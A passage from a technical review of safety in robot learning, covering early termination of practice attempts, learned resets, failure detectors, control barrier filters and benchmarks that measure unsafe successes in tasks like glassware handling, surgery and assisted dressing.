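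A final reward of zero can also encourage an agent to end an attempt early. In one of Sun's tests, an agent crosses a maze with areas of lava and loses 0.1 units per step, for up to 32 steps, until it reaches the goal. An agent that never finds the goal loses 3.2 units, so with no penalty for lava it would do better to step into the lava immediately. Sun and colleagues set the penalty at −10 to prevent this. However, in their navigation tests, larger penalties led to fewer violations but also to less success at the task.

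Early termination saves practice because the policy doesn't have to learn what to do in forbidden states. The paper gives a formula for deterministic tasks in which the robot can't leave those states once it enters them. With $|S|$ states, of which $|S_c|$ are forbidden, the worst-case reward lost during learning falls by a factor of at least

$$\frac{|S|}{|S| - |S_c| + 1}$$

If half of 1,000 states are forbidden, the factor is about 2. The benefit can be much larger in practice. In a test with simulated robots practicing hopping and walking, neither of the two algorithms learned to move forward unless a fall ended the attempt.

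### How stops narrow experience

Ending attempts early has a drawback, which is that the policy explores less of its environment. In the maze, an agent that moved at random stayed much closer to its starting point when lava ended the attempt. Sun and colleagues added a small memory network that summarizes the last few steps, to help the policy handle places it had rarely visited. With this network, the learning algorithm succeeded 10 out of 10 times in an easy maze and 8 out of 10 in a hard one, compared with 2 out of 10 in each without it.

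Strict limits can also make a task impossible to learn. Sun and colleagues describe a map where the only way out of the starting area crosses a strip that counts toward the safety limit. The task permits one crossing, but an agent whose attempts always end at the strip never learns what to do on the other side. Similarly, a cup robot couldn't learn to open a drawer if every attempt ended when it first touched the drawer.

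*CaT* (2024), a method for training walking robots, uses a softer rule. The larger the violation, the more likely the learning algorithm is to ignore any reward that comes after it. Because the robot keeps moving, the policy can still learn how to get back within the limits, but the rule doesn't physically protect anything.

Another weakness of soft rules is that the best policy may keep breaking a limit slightly if the extra reward exceeds the expected loss from termination, according to *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026). Soft rules therefore suit simulation or minor violations, but a real arm also needs a limit that stops it.

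### Avoiding stops is not the same as doing the task

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, trained a simulated lunar lander whose supervisor stopped it if it descended too fast near the ground. One method, which learned only from these stops, produced a lander that avoided them by never approaching the ground. Similarly, a robot meant to handle a cup could avoid every stop by never touching the cup.

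The team's method also rewards the policy for staying close to an earlier policy, which can come from behavior cloning. With this addition, the lander learned to land. The demonstrations show what the robot is supposed to do, which stopping attempts early does not.

The timing of stops also affects learning. Delaying each stop by a fixed number of steps made it harder to tell which action had caused the stop. The method that relied only on stops got worse, while the one with an earlier policy held up. The second result is encouraging for real robots because people and failure detectors often react late, although the supervisors in these tests were simulated.

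In other tests, Pronovost and colleagues had the simulated supervisor make random mistakes, both stopping acceptable actions and overlooking bad ones. The method with an earlier policy tolerated high levels of both kinds of error and consistently did better than the one that relied only on stops.

### Learning to reset

Practice also requires a reset after each attempt, which Hu's team did by hand. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained a second policy to do the reset and also used it to decide when to end an attempt early. Earlier work had used learned resets or hand-written safety policies.

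The two policies take turns. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy earns reward for returning the robot and objects to their starting state. The reset policy also learns an estimate, $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$, of how well it could restore that starting state if the robot took action $a$ in state $s$. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, this is roughly the probability that the reset would succeed.

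Before the robot executes an action from the forward policy, the program checks whether

$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a) < Q_{\min}$$

If the reset policy probably couldn't undo an action, the robot doesn't take that action, and the reset policy takes over. For example, if the forward policy is about to push the cup off the counter and the reset policy probably couldn't retrieve it from the floor, the robot doesn't push it. A person resets the scene only after the reset policy has failed a set number of times in a row.

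In a simulated task where an arm pushes a puck, allowing one reset attempt cut manual resets by 64% compared with resetting by hand after every attempt at the task. Allowing four reset attempts cut them further, to about 14% of the original number, and reduced the reward by less than 25%. Raising the early-abort threshold, which made the robot more cautious, cut manual resets by 33% with nearly the same reward.

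Regular resets can also help the policy learn. In a task where a robot catches a ball in a cup, a policy that practiced without resets kept the ball in the cup once it was there, so it never learned to catch the ball from below. When a separate reset policy took the ball out again, the policy learning the task got more practice.

The main weakness of these early aborts is that the robot can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one, as Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge. A real robot might therefore break several glasses before its estimates became useful. The method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, whether the robot has broken a glass or pushed a block out of reach.

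### When large policies practice with few resets

*CRONOS* tests how well two VLAs, OpenVLA and SpatialVLA, learn when scene resets are rare. The models practiced 16 simulated tasks in which a robot puts an object on a plate or other receptacle. Each task lasted 80 steps, and the next began with the objects where the last had left them.

| Scene reset after every | OpenVLA success | SpatialVLA success |
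|---|---|---|
| 1 task | 65% | 65% |
| 4 tasks | 37% | 25% |
| 32 tasks | 0% | 2% |

Part of the problem was the arm's position. Returning only the arm to its usual pose before each task raised SpatialVLA's success rate by 25 percentage points with resets every four tasks and by 10 points with resets every 32. The researchers therefore kept this arm reset when they later compared ways of resetting the scene for SpatialVLA.

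| Scene resets during practice | Success |
|---|---|
| Every 32 tasks | 14% |
| Every 4 tasks at first, then every 32 | 40% |
| Every 32 tasks, and whenever an object was out of reach or off the table | 64% |

The last rule nearly matched the 65% from resetting before every task. It also did best when each method was limited to 1,000 resets, so the benefit didn't come just from resetting more often. Once an object is out of reach, every further attempt fails, and the policy gets no reward to learn from. However, the rule uses exact object positions from the simulator, which a real robot would have to estimate from camera images. The rule is also applied only between tasks, so the result supports resetting scenes where further attempts would fail, but doesn't test whether to stop an attempt partway through.

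In *CRONOS*, training the VLA to reset the scene itself worked no better than resetting every 32 tasks. The paper explains that the reset was as hard to learn as the task, and that the robot could still get into states it couldn't undo. This is consistent with *Leave no Trace*, because the learned reset in *CRONOS* had no early abort to keep the robot out of those states.

### Does a policy that is always stopped learn to recover?

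If every attempt ends at the first error, the policy never practices what to do next. *Stubborn* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a humanoid robot that imitates recorded human movements. Training for such robots usually ends an attempt as soon as the robot strays too far from the recording, for example by falling.

The team instead ended the attempt with a 0.5% probability at each step while the error remained large. At 50 steps per second, this gives the robot an average of four seconds to get up. They compared this rule with a fixed limit of four seconds and with a version that had neither. They then pushed the simulated robot hard 40 times under each trained policy, and the table shows the share of pushes after which it returned to the recorded movement.

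| Training rule | Recovered, strict standard | Recovered, looser standard |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 55% | 62.5% |
| 0.5% chance of ending at each step | 90% | 100% |
| Fixed limit of four seconds | 97.5% | 97.5% |

The paper doesn't define exactly how the first version ended its attempts, so this doesn't isolate the effect of immediate stopping. The fixed limit produced the most recoveries by the strict standard, but the policy sometimes stood still during a difficult movement and resumed afterwards. Removing all error-based stops also made the imitation less accurate, with an average body-position error of 56 mm compared with 49 mm. Some risk of being stopped therefore seems useful, as long as the robot has time to recover.

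*CRONOS* provides related evidence for robot arms. Policies that practiced with a reset every four tasks did better in disordered scenes than policies with a reset before every task. With overlapping objects, SpatialVLA's success rate was 64.3% compared with 55.2%, and OpenVLA's was 59.3% compared with 55.4%. The policies with fewer resets were also better at performing several tasks in a row. But with a reset only every 32 tasks, the scene became so disordered that the policies learned almost nothing.

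The objection therefore holds for errors that a robot can safely practice correcting. After a missed grasp, a practicing cup robot should probably have a few seconds to try again. If the arm jams the cup against the drawer, the attempt should end at once, because what the robot might learn doesn't justify the risk of a broken cup or an injured hand. In a simulator, even the jammed attempt can continue, since the damage isn't real. People can also demonstrate recoveries without waiting for the robot to fail.

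How much recovery a policy has to learn also depends on how the robot will be used after training. If the robot will still stop at the same limits, it will seldom need skills for states beyond them, except when its failure detector misses something. The limits can also change during training. Ainsworth and colleagues suggest starting with a narrow region and widening it over time. In *Leave no Trace*, the region widens automatically as the reset policy learns to undo more of the robot's actions.

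## When do stopping and resetting cease to be enough?

No amount of practice will teach a reset policy to mend a broken glass. Stopping, resetting and trying again protect people and property only while five conditions hold:

1. Harm builds up after a start that a monitor can detect.
2. The alarm and the stop come before the serious harm.
3. The robot, and whatever it is holding or touching, is safe once it stops.
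4. Someone or something can fully restore the scene.
5. A new attempt can end differently.

If nobody can restore the scene or every attempt would end the same way, stopping still limits the damage, but restarting mostly adds risk.

### Glass that breaks at first contact

A wine glass that hits the rim of a dishwasher rack can break within milliseconds, before any monitor reacts. In the earlier model, nearly all of this harm is part of $h_0$, which stopping can't reduce. Suppose a stop could prevent only 10% of the expected breakage in each attempt. At 1.6 attempts per task (the average in the earlier example with three attempts allowed), the loop would break up to $0.9 \times 1.6 = 1.44$ times as many glasses as a single unmonitored attempt.

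Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, model both sudden and gradual damage in a simulator add-on that gives each object a health score. The mechanical damage at each step is

$$d = \Lambda \max(\alpha F_\parallel + \beta F_\perp - E,\ 0)$$

Here $F_\parallel$ is the contact force along the object's acceleration, as in an impact, and $F_\perp$ is the remaining force, as in steady squeezing. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each force counts, $E$ is the load the object can bear, and $\Lambda$ is how quickly damage accumulates above that load. The score starts at 100 and only falls. Stopping shortens the time spent above $E$, which helps if a gripper squeezes a carton for several seconds but not if an impact lasts a single step.

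Excessive forces tend to be brief. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) timed unsafe events on LIBERO and on RoboCasa-365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. In attempts that exceeded a force limit, the longest stretch above it typically lasted one control step on LIBERO and four on RoboCasa-365, at most 200 milliseconds, with little gradual buildup. When the robot tilted a held object too far or pushed a neighboring one aside, the unsafe condition typically lasted 24 to 57 steps. A monitor therefore has time to respond to a tilting cup but very little time to respond to a collision. The simulator smooths out short impacts, so the exact forces are uncertain.

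### A confident wrong action

An alarm may also never sound, because some detectors miss errors that a policy makes confidently. Park, In and colleagues (2026) show in *ManiPhysicsBench* that a routine action can be such an error. They had ten policies handle fragile items in SimplerEnv, a simulated benchmark, and calculated whether each grip would have damaged the item. One policy, CogACT, completed the egg task in 91.7% of attempts and squeezed the egg past its damage threshold in every one of them. Nine of the ten policies never completed the task with the egg intact.

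Park and colleagues found that most gripper commands were close to fully open or fully closed, with a similar pattern for eggs, cherry tomatoes and walnuts. Training data often records the gripper's position only as "open" or "closed", so the policy isn't directly taught how far to close on a fragile object. They didn't test failure detectors, but these policies normally close the gripper fully, so a detector that scores unfamiliar images or disagreement among plans would probably still give a low score. A force limit would help only if someone had set it low enough to protect eggs.

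### Damage during successful attempts

The egg attempts counted as successes, so a loop that resets after task failures would never have intervened. Several benchmarks from 2026 measure how often robots complete tasks unsafely by scoring safety separately from task success.

Fan and colleagues apply eight rules, including limits of 200 newtons on contact force, 5 millimeters on how far a neighboring object may move, and 15 degrees on the tilt of a carried object. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks more than 23,000 simulated attempts for events such as spills, collisions and steps done in the wrong order. Balaji and colleagues tested GR00T, a VLA from NVIDIA, on eight household tasks. It opened a microwave door in 92% of attempts but did so without damage in only 4%.

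| Source and test | Share of completed attempts that were unsafe |
|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, household tasks | 6% to 21%, depending on the policy |
| Fan and colleagues, LIBERO | About 19% on average |
| Fan and colleagues, RoboCasa-365 | 38% to 56%, depending on the policy |
| Park and colleagues, fragile items in SimplerEnv | 72% |
| Park and colleagues, fragile items in LIBERO | 85% |
| Balaji and colleagues, eight tasks with GR00T | 0% to 100%, depending on the task |

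These shares aren't comparable because the rules differ. Moving a neighboring object by 6 millimeters breaks one of Fan and colleagues' rules but may harm nothing. In the RoboCasa-365 task of moving an item from a drawer to the counter, every successful attempt by every policy broke a rule, which suggests a problem with the task or the rule. Park and colleagues deliberately chose fragile items and haven't yet confirmed their damage predictions on real items.

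High success rates don't rule out unsafe behavior. Fifteen policies that succeeded in more than 90% of LIBERO attempts broke at least one rule in 18% to 28% of their attempts. Across 18,000 attempts on both benchmarks, 58% of failures and 22% of successes were unsafe. Because successes were much more common, they made up about two thirds of all unsafe attempts. Even a perfect failure detector that stopped the robot instantly would not have interrupted these unsafe successes.

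In some tasks, unsafe contact may be part of how the robot succeeds. In *SafeManip*, Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) counted violations per opportunity to commit one. On food-plating tasks, the rate was about 0.10 in successful attempts and 0.06 in all attempts.

There is less evidence from real robots. Fan and colleagues found that 4 of 26 successful attempts with a small robot arm were unsafe. Balaji and colleagues trained policies to shelve a cereal box and pour water near a laptop, without giving them information about damage. These policies completed 14 of 20 attempts, but only one of those 14 avoided problems such as a toppled bottle or a wet laptop.

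A low violation rate can also mislead. Some of Peng and colleagues' policies looked safe in 78% to 83% of attempts because they often touched nothing. Of the attempts in which they touched an object, 30% to 54% included a violation.

### A robot that is already falling

Even a timely alarm is little use if the robot can't stop safely, as with a humanoid that falls when it loses power. *Recovery-Guided Model-Based Diffusion for Safety-Critical Legged Locomotion* (2026) gives a precise test for this. Let $h(x)$ be the safety margin in state $x$, where a negative value means unsafe. Starting from $x$, let a fixed recovery program control the robot, and call the states that follow $x_0, x_1, x_2$ and so on. The recovery value is the worst margin along the way:

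$$V(x) = \inf_{k \ge 0} h(x_k)$$

The robot can recover safely only if $V(x) \ge 0$. Suppose a humanoid falls if it leans more than 20 degrees. At a lean of 10 degrees, it still has a margin of 10 degrees. But if its momentum would carry it to 25 degrees before the recovery program could straighten it, its lowest margin, $V$, is −5 degrees. The fall is then unavoidable with that program, even though the robot still looks safe. If the recovery program just cuts the power, $V$ is negative for almost every standing position.

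A stop has to begin while the recovery value is still positive, which may be well before a camera shows anything wrong. Calculating this value relies on an accurate model of the robot's motion, so an extra margin is needed to allow for pushes or uneven floors.

### Scenes that only look restored

In planning theory, an action is irreversible if no plan has even a chance of returning to the starting state from every possible outcome (*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, 2026). By this strict standard, carrying a glass across a kitchen is irreversible because the glass might break. A robot that refused all such actions would do little housework, so designers have to consider how likely the bad outcome is.

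*REACH* (Ke, Chen and colleagues, CVPR 2026) acknowledges that its recovery method depends on reversibility. The method works with diffusion policies, which generate actions by refining random noise. When an error detector flags the recent part of an attempt as unusual, the robot retreats, and the system steers the policy away from the actions that led there. In real-world tests, the full system raised success at opening a drawer from 23% to 35% and at folding clothes from 28% to 38%.

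The supplement, *Explicit Recovery Behavior for Diffusion Policies*, calls environment reversibility "a fundamental assumption" of the method. It notes that some actions may permanently disturb the scene as soon as the robot carries them out, but it traces many of these failures to bad action samples, which are generated before the arm moves. REACH therefore screens the samples and draws new ones before the robot does something it can't undo.

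The screening can work only if the detector flags a bad sample as unusual, so a routine full-force grip would probably pass even on an egg. The method also roughly triples the number of repeated trials at the hardest points of a task, which is reasonable with a drawer but risky with a glass.

Other changes last until someone notices them. In *SafeManip*, a gripper that has touched raw food must be sanitized before it touches clean dishes. Violations of this rule lasted longer than any others on the kitchen tasks, partly because the contamination is built into the tasks. Even if a reset returned every dish to its position in a reference photograph, the next attempt would still spread the contamination.

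Repeated attempts can also wear out the robot. *RedVLA* (2026), which sets up hazards for VLAs in simulation, describes an arm that tried to push a plate toward a stove and kept pressing on the tabletop. Over repeated attempts, the contact force built up to more than 100 newtons. Another arm struck the table more than three times while trying to grasp cream cheese. On a real robot, resetting the scene would not undo any strain on the joints.

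*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a vial whose cap slips while a robot is handling it. Returning the arm to its earlier pose doesn't restore the vial, because the cap may have moved and the threads may have partly disengaged. The survey recommends supporting the vial first, then looking again or probing it gently, either of which can be more useful than another full attempt.

### A task the policy can't do

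Even a perfect reset won't help if the policy can't do the task. Landeg and Tambe suggest three reasons why a retry might go differently after a retreat: the arm returns only approximately to its earlier position, the scene has changed, or the policy samples different actions. Their experiments don't show which of these matters most.

*RedVLA* includes a case where none of them would likely help. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, but the bottom drawer was already open and in the way. The arm stayed nearly still while pushing with more than 100 newtons. An exact reset would leave the bottom drawer open and recreate the problem.

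Some policies fail much more broadly. In Park and colleagues' LIBERO tests, five of the twelve policies failed every attempt at all nine tasks. In two of the six task groups in Peng and colleagues' tests, every policy succeeded safely in fewer than 2% of attempts. At that rate, even three independent attempts would produce a safe success less than 6% of the time.

*Physical AI* advises that a recovery should change whatever caused the failure. For example, the robot may need to carefully withdraw and realign a jammed part. If the cause remains unresolved, the robot should stop or ask for help, even if it has restarts left.

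### Surgery: what an alarm can and can't do

Surgeons already operate some robots by remote control, so routine operations could supply demonstrations for imitation learning. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, built FoMo-FD, a failure detector for surgical robot policies learned by imitation. In two simulated tasks, the robot picked up a needle and placed a ring over a post. In two more tasks on a real da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot adapted for research, it pulled back synthetic tissue and inserted a shunt, a small tube.

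The detector learns from successful demonstrations to predict how the camera image should change over four steps, given the recent images and the commands sent to the instrument. It scores how far the actual image differs from that prediction. Each image may look normal even though the sequence is wrong, for example when the instrument pulls and the tissue doesn't follow. The alarm threshold for each task is the highest score from 19 successful attempts, chosen to target a 5% false-alarm rate.

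The test set had 80 successful attempts and 320 failed ones, which covered 20 kinds of failure. Ninety of the failures arose naturally, and the researchers caused the other 230, for example by opening the gripper, holding the tissue in place or adding blood to the images.

| Detector | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| FoMo-FD, wrist camera | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| FoMo-FD, wrist camera, ignoring commands | 83.4% | 3.8% |
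| Flow-model score adapted from FAIL-Detect, wrist camera | 61.9% | 2.5% |
| FoMo-FD, fixed camera | 46.2% | 0% |
| Action-chunk entropy adapted from FIPER | 29.4% | 0% |

The camera position mattered more than the use of commands because the wrist camera gives a closer view of the instrument's tip. The detector caught 98.7% of the failures the researchers caused but 87.8% of the natural ones, and the lower figure is probably the better guide to real use.

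On average, alarms from the wrist camera came 0.98 seconds after the failure began. The delay was 0.07 seconds when the instrument lost its grip on tissue, but 3.44 seconds when the needle started in an unfamiliar place. At an assumed speed of 10 millimeters per second, an instrument moves about 10 millimeters in 0.98 seconds. That movement may be harmless above the tissue but could cause serious injury next to an artery.

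An alarm can't undo a cut to the wrong tissue, but it can keep the cut from getting longer and summon the surgeon, who may be able to clamp a vessel or stitch the wound. An automatic retreat could make the injury worse if the instrument is still gripping tissue or holding a vessel closed. None of the four tasks involves cutting, and FoMo-FD doesn't attempt recovery, so the results show that it can detect failures but not that it would reduce harm to patients.

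Stopping and resetting could still suit some steps of an operation. If the robot misses a needle lying in the open, it can usually try again. *Physical AI* recommends checking the conditions before an irreversible step and resolving any doubt while correction is still possible, which for a cut means before the blade touches the patient.

### Blocks, glassware and sleeves

The same five conditions give different answers for three jobs that a robot arm might do.

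| Condition | Sorting plastic blocks | Loading glassware | Helping a person dress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm builds up after a detectable start | Yes, and it is usually minor | No, an impact can break a glass at once | Sometimes: a snag tightens gradually, but a blow is immediate |
| Alarm and stop come in time | Usually | Often not | Only if the robot senses force well |
| The stopped state is safe | Yes | Only if the gripper keeps its hold | Not if the sleeve stays tight |
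| The scene can return to its start | Yes, unless a block is out of reach | Not after a break or a crack | Not fully, because the person may be hurt or tired |
| A new attempt can end differently | Yes, unless the policy confuses the blocks | Yes after a missed grasp, less so if the policy can't locate the glass | Yes, if the cause of the snag is gone |

Sorting blocks comes closest to meeting all five. The loop fails if a block rolls out of reach, or if the policy mistakes orange blocks for red ones after every reset. Neither failure does much harm, so a restart limit and a call for help are probably enough.

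Stopping and resetting are no longer enough for glassware after the first hard contact, because resetting the scene can't repair the glass. The policy is also more likely to make mistakes with glassware. *GuidedVLA* (2026) reports that one VLA, π0, sometimes grasped beside small objects, and that this problem was worse with transparent laboratory glassware because of refraction and reflections. Restarting is reasonable after a grasp that never touched the glass, but not after a collision, because a glass with a hairline crack might pass a camera check after the reset, then break during the next attempt or in someone's hand.

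Dressing a person can fail any of the conditions because the person is part of the scene. In *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a robot with 12 people in 264 trials. On average, the sleeve covered 85% of the arm's length, even though participants moved their arms. The researchers note that a slight change in elbow angle can snag the garment where the camera can't see it, so their policy also uses force readings. According to *Dressing in Motion* (2026), many earlier methods assume that the arm stays still. A reset to a fixed starting arrangement would rely on the same assumption.

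In *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing*, Rafiq, James and colleagues (2025) involve the person in the decision instead. Their robot treats forces up to 15 newtons as normal, forces from 15 to 35 as a possible snag and anything higher as hazardous, in which case it pauses and asks the person what to do. The person can free the sleeve by hand while the arm yields, let the robot try to free it, or end the task. Reporting pain can also make the robot slow down, and it abandons the task if the pain continues.

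Pausing alone could leave the sleeve pulling on the arm, so the robot also has to yield or back off. The force limits came from trials in which an occupational therapist dressed seven healthy people who imitated the postures of stroke patients, but a frail person might be hurt at less than 35 newtons. Even after the sleeve comes free, only the person can tell whether their arm is ready for another attempt.

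## Which other safeguards does a policy need?

A robot that loads glassware or helps someone dress needs safeguards beyond stopping and resetting. Some harm happens before the robot stops, some failures recur after every reset, and sometimes the robot can't determine whether it is safe to continue. Different safeguards address these problems, and they can interfere with each other.

### Limits on speed, force and workspace

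The simplest way to reduce harm at first contact is to have the robot's controller cap the arm's speed and force and keep it inside a set region, whatever the policy outputs. These limits lower $h_0$, the expected harm that a stop can't prevent.

Suppose an arm with an effective mass $m$ hits a hand that lies against a table, and the hand behaves like a spring of stiffness $k$. All the arm's kinetic energy goes into the spring, so the peak force is

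$$F = v\sqrt{mk}$$

An arm moving at 1 m/s presses with about 610 newtons, and one moving at 0.25 m/s with about 150, assuming a mass of 5 kg and a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per meter. The arm has to move slower than about 0.46 m/s to stay under the 280 newtons that ISO/TS 15066 allows on the back of the hand at initial contact. The force peaks roughly 13 milliseconds after contact, long before a camera-based monitor could react, so the speed limit has to apply before contact.

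Moving slowly makes a robot safer, but a 20-second movement takes 80 seconds at a quarter of the speed. Force limits still have to suit the object. Workspace limits can keep the arm away from a stove or a person's chair, but not from the drawer's edge.

### Filters that change an action before the robot executes it

Fixed limits stay the same even when the nearest obstacle is a meter away. A safety filter checks each action against the current scene and, if the action is unsafe, replaces it with the closest safe one.

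Many filters use a control barrier function. This is a function $h(x)$ of the robot's state $x$ that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The filter allows an action $a$ only if

$$\dot h(x,a) + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0$$

Here $\dot h$ is the safety margin's rate of change under that action, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large but can't shrink at all once it reaches zero.

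Suppose an arm moves straight toward a wall at speed $v$, and $h$ is the remaining distance in meters. The distance shrinks at rate $v$, so $\dot h = -v$. With $\alpha(h) = 2h$, the condition becomes $v \le 2h$. Now say the policy keeps commanding 0.5 m/s.

| Distance to the wall | Highest speed allowed | Speed after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 1.00 m/s | 0.50 m/s |
| 25 cm | 0.50 m/s | 0.50 m/s |
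| 10 cm | 0.20 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| 1 cm | 0.02 m/s | 0.02 m/s |

The filter does nothing until the arm is 25 cm from the wall. From there, the distance halves about every 0.35 seconds and never reaches zero. The filter doesn't change motion along the wall or away from it.

The guarantee assumes that the filter has an accurate position for the wall. If the wall is 2 cm closer than the camera indicates, the arm touches it at 0.04 m/s, which is harmless for a wall but perhaps not for a wine glass. The guarantee also assumes that the filter checks often enough. If it checked only once per eight-action chunk, or every 0.8 seconds in the earlier example, it would allow 0.2 m/s at a distance of 10 cm, and the arm would travel 16 cm before the next check. The filter therefore has to check every action, even when the policy outputs them in chunks. The arm also has to be able to slow down as fast as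 the filter requires, which here is at most 1 m/s².

### What a filter does to the policy's success rate

A filter can prevent every collision while the robot still fails its task. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a real arm that had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer while an obstacle blocked the direct path. A camera system located the obstacle, and the filter kept an ellipsoid around the robot's hand from touching an ellipsoid around the obstacle. The table shows the results for π0.5, with 20 attempts per task for each version.

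| Version | Sponge task completed | Drawer task completed | Attempts without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 30% | 45% | 0% |
| Filter | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Filter, varied demonstrations | 65% | 75% | 100% |
| Filter, demonstrations of avoiding obstacles | 75% | 90% | 100% |

The filter pushed the arm off the path it had learned and into states that the demonstrations didn't cover. This is the problem of compounding errors again, except that the safeguard causes the first deviation. The remedy was to record demonstrations that reach the goal by different routes. All versions used the same number of demonstrations, so the improvement came from their variety. Even demonstrations recorded without any obstacle helped a good deal.

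The policy still needed the filter after training on varied demonstrations. Without it, the policy avoided collisions on the sponge task in 80% of attempts with familiar obstacles and 50% with unfamiliar ones. The filter's perfect collision record is also limited evidence, because its geometry covered only the hand and one obstacle and didn't protect against elbow collisions.

*Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a related way for a robot to get stuck. When an action would move the robot into an obstacle, the closest safe action is often to stop just in front of it. Repeating that correction keeps the robot safe but never takes it around the obstacle. The paper proposes keeping the barrier condition and adding a preference for safe actions that follow a route past the obstacle.

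Another approach changes the robot's timing but not its path. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter for diffusion policies that brakes along the path the policy has planned, so the robot stays in familiar states. It calculates the set of positions the robot could reach under uncertainty to determine when to brake. In simulation and three real tasks near people, the filter outperformed barrier functions and similar methods by up to 68% in task success. Braking suits situations where a person reaches across the table and then withdraws, but as Huang and colleagues point out, it can't get the robot past an obstacle that stays put.

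### When the filter misjudges the scene

A barrier function protects only against the hazards someone has put into it. AEGIS, the filter in *VLSA* (2025), uses a vision-language model to pick out the most critical obstacle, then applies a barrier condition to that obstacle. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, tested AEGIS on eight simulated settings in which a robot handles objects near an obstacle. It avoided collisions in 32% to 100% of attempts, depending on the setting, and averaged about 75%, compared with 23% for the unfiltered policy. Their own filter reached 84% but took about 50% more steps than AEGIS.

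Those figures are a big improvement on no filter, but they fall well short of a guarantee. The mathematics holds for the obstacle as the program represents it, so choosing the wrong obstacle or estimating its shape poorly is enough to make the mathematics no longer apply to the real scene.

When a hazard can't easily be measured as a distance, researchers train a network to recognize failure in camera images and build the filter from its output. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) shows a filter of this type that prevented a bag from spilling but also stopped the policy from lifting it. The paper attributes part of the problem to training the network to classify images only as "failed" or "not failed". The output of such a network is nearly the same for all actions until just before a failure, so the filter can't use it to identify slightly safer actions.

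### TAIL-Safe: correcting actions that are likely to fail

Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, built a learned filter that estimates whether an action leads toward success. It uses three criteria:

- visibility: the object stays in the camera's view
- recognizability: the image resembles those in the demonstrations
- graspability: the gripper's pose suits a firm grip on the object

A small network combines the three scores with weights that depend on the stage of the task. It has to, because the gripper inevitably hides the object while closing around it. The combined score $h$ is positive if the task still looks achievable. A second network then estimates the lowest score over the rest of the attempt:

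$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k h(s_{t+k},a_{t+k})\right]$$

The expectation is over what happens if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy, and $\gamma$ discounts later steps. If $Q$ is at least zero, the robot executes the action. Otherwise, the program nudges the action in the direction that raises $Q$ fastest:

$$a \leftarrow a + \eta\,\frac{\nabla_a Q}{\lVert \nabla_a Q \rVert}$$

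It repeats this until $Q$ is no longer negative, for at most ten steps. On average it needs 2.3.

Training the networks requires failed attempts. To collect these without breaking anything, Ahmed and Begum reconstructed the scene in a simulator from 100 photographs, which took about 20 minutes. They ran the policy there about 500 times per task, moving objects by up to 5 cm and turning them by up to 30 degrees. About 40% of these attempts failed.

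The tests used two tasks, picking up a particular candy and putting it in a bowl. Under similar disturbances, the policy alone succeeded in 20% to 25% of attempts. With TAIL-Safe, it succeeded in 100%, across 200 simulated and 50 real attempts per task. The baseline rates can't all be exact, since 25% of 50 is 12.5, but rounding can't explain a gain this large.

A separate test measured detection on 270 simulated attempts at the candy task, of which 118 were unsafe. The method correctly classified every safe attempt and 98.3% of the unsafe ones, but when the three criteria had equal weights, it classified every attempt as unsafe. Warnings came an average of 0.41 seconds in advance. With the reaction time and brakes assumed earlier, an arm moving at 0.25 m/s could stop in that time, but one moving at 1 m/s would need half a second.

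Ahmed and Begum also measured disagreement among five separately trained copies of the policy. This was barely better than guessing, because the copies tended to choose the same wrong action. So a filter like this could catch the confident errors that disagreement-based detectors miss.

However, "safe" in this work means likely to complete the task, not harmless. None of the three criteria measures force, so a well-aligned grip that crushes an egg could score highly. The estimates become unreliable for disturbances larger than those used in training, and there is no formal guarantee even within that range. Predictions from the reconstructed scene were also slightly optimistic, with success predicted for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality.

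### A second policy for getting back to safety

Adjusting one action may not be enough if the robot needs several coordinated movements to get out of danger. *Recovery RL* (2020) uses a separate learned recovery policy, which takes control when a safety violation is likely and guides the robot away from it. The task policy pursues only the task reward. The reset policy in *Leave no Trace* instead returns the scene to its starting state so that practice can continue.

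Before the task policy begins to practice, the method learns from existing data where violations happen. In six simulated settings, it achieved 2 to 20 times as many task successes per violation as earlier methods, and about 3 times as many on a real robot that had to avoid obstacles. However, the data must include violations, or the recovery policy can't learn what to avoid, and nobody wants to record violations involving glassware or people. A reconstructed scene like TAIL-Safe's is one way to get those recordings.

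### Changing the policy after a failure

Filters don't help much when the policy keeps choosing the wrong approach. In LEAF, a record of earlier attempts made later ones more successful, but a policy trained by imitation usually has no memory for storing one. FAR, the retry method from Hao and colleagues, stores what was learned from earlier attempts in the policy's weights.

After a failed attempt, a learned value function estimates how close the robot was to success at each moment. The program marks the 10% of action chunks during which that estimate fell most. For each of these, it samples 64 alternatives from the policy, discards those too similar to the failed chunk or too far from it, and keeps the eight with the highest estimated value. It then trains the policy for ten steps to prefer the alternatives, using the loss

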